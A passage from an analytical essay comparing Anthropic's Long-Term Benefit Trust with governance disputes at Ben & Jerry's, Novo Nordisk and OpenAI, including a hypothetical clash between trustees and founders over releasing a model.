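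The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments continue. But five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and a plan to replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). According to benjerry1, a newsletter that sides with the former directors, the same judge said in April that a breach of the merger agreement was likely, but let a board meeting go ahead without them. If that is right, the owner could change the board's members long before a court decided whether it was allowed to.

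Ben & Jerry's and its owner, Magnum, dispute this account. Wells-Spackman reports that Alex Gerrity, a spokesperson for Ben & Jerry's, said the new appointments give the company the right governance under the merger agreement. *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Magnum calling the ousted chair, Anuradha Mittal, "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that an audit of the foundation found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, though the foundation's own brief states that the audit found no wrongdoing. If Magnum is right, Ben & Jerry's had a real problem with guardians whom nobody else could remove, which is the danger Anthropic's designers had in mind when they added the failsafe.

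Anthropic's Trust is better protected against what Magnum did. Magnum owned all of Ben & Jerry's and could rewrite its bylaws, whereas nobody owns all of Anthropic, and the Trust's seats come with a share that the charter created. The Trust's finances are more of a concern. According to the brief, Unilever gave the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years, and the foundation could not last long without that money. Trustees who went to court over an override would need expensive lawyers, and the Trust's only known source of money is Anthropic.

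### Companies that foundations control

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, and most get less attention because they have fewer public fights. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had one in October 2025, when its board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could not agree on new directors. The foundation owns a little over a quarter of the company's stock but has about 77% of the votes. The company's chair and six other independent directors said they would leave, and on November 14 the foundation elected a new board led by the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company.

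No revolt like OpenAI's followed when the foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board. The foundation had the votes, and investors could understand its argument, because the company had been losing ground to an American rival and its share price had fallen steeply. The foundation wanted a faster recovery and was not asking anyone to give up profit. The episode is therefore good evidence that a foundation can replace a board, but little evidence about whether it would do so for a mission that reduced profit.

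The best research on foundation-owned companies comes from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors, who work mainly with Danish data. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary owners.

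In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 to learn why some do better than others. They measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from the company's, and found that companies performed better where the separation was greater. Anthropic's Trust does well by this measure, since no trustee sits on the company's board, while OpenAI's foundation does badly.

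There are several reasons for caution in applying these results to Anthropic:

- Founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations, so these companies may have been likely to survive anyway.
- The studies measure profit and survival, and a company can do well on both while neglecting its mission.
- Many of these foundations exist partly to keep the company going, so they seldom have to choose between the mission and the business.
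- Danish foundations usually own a large part of the company and collect dividends from it. The Trust's single share brings it no dividends and no claim on Anthropic's value.
- A public agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises the foundations and can remove their board members for serious failures.

The table sets the four structures side by side.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
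| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Power over the company's board** | Appoints and removes all directors | Chose their successors under a contract, until the owner changed the rules | About 77% of shareholder votes | Four of seven seats, one of them subject to a committee's consent |
| **Financial interest** | About 26% of the company | None known | Over a quarter of the company | None |
| **Funding and information** | Stock it can sell, and a contractual right to staff and research | Depended on the owner | Dividends, other investments and its own staff | May request information and resources from the company |
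| **Outside enforcer** | Two attorneys general | Courts, but the directors cannot sue for the company | Danish Business Authority | The company itself and long-standing stockholders |

### If the trustees took on the founders

Suppose the directors elected by the Trust dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive because he insisted on releasing a model they thought dangerous. If most of Anthropic's staff sided with him, the OpenAI case suggests he would soon get his job back.

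If Amodei were fired, he would be in a stronger position than Altman was. Altman owned no stock in OpenAI and lost his board seat along with his job. Amodei would probably keep his board seat, which the trustees don't control. He would probably also keep his part in the founders' majority, unless the founders' agreement ties it to employment. Anthropic's employees and founders may also be able to abolish the Trust by vote, whereas OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave.

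The timing of a fight could also matter, because companies usually stop employees from selling stock for some months after a listing. A fight in the first half of 2027 might come while thousands of people were waiting to sell their shares, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023. Employees who had since sold would have less to fear from a fall in the price, and might find it easier to side with the trustees.

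The trustees would have a better chance of prevailing in a dispute over one model than in one over who leads the company. If the directors they appointed voted to delay a model and published the test results that worried them, employees could judge the evidence without having to choose between the board and a leader they admired. Some would probably agree with the delay, since many joined because of the mission. OpenAI's directors never tried this, so their defeat is weak evidence that it would fail.

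Founders who wanted to weaken the Trust might not need an open conflict either. Magnum used new eligibility rules to push out Ben & Jerry's directors, while the charity's money ran out. At Anthropic, similar moves would be changing the trustees' terms, repeatedly rejecting candidates for the seat that needs consent, or making safety reports less informative. Employees are much less likely to organise over these moves than over the dismissal of a founder.

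Novo Nordisk's experience suggests that the trustees could replace Anthropic's leaders most easily after a commercial failure, when employees and investors had also lost faith in them, and least easily when the company was growing fast and the only objection was about safety. But these cases include only fights that became public. A foundation that quietly talked its company out of a bad decision would leave no such record, so the cases probably make mission safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are.
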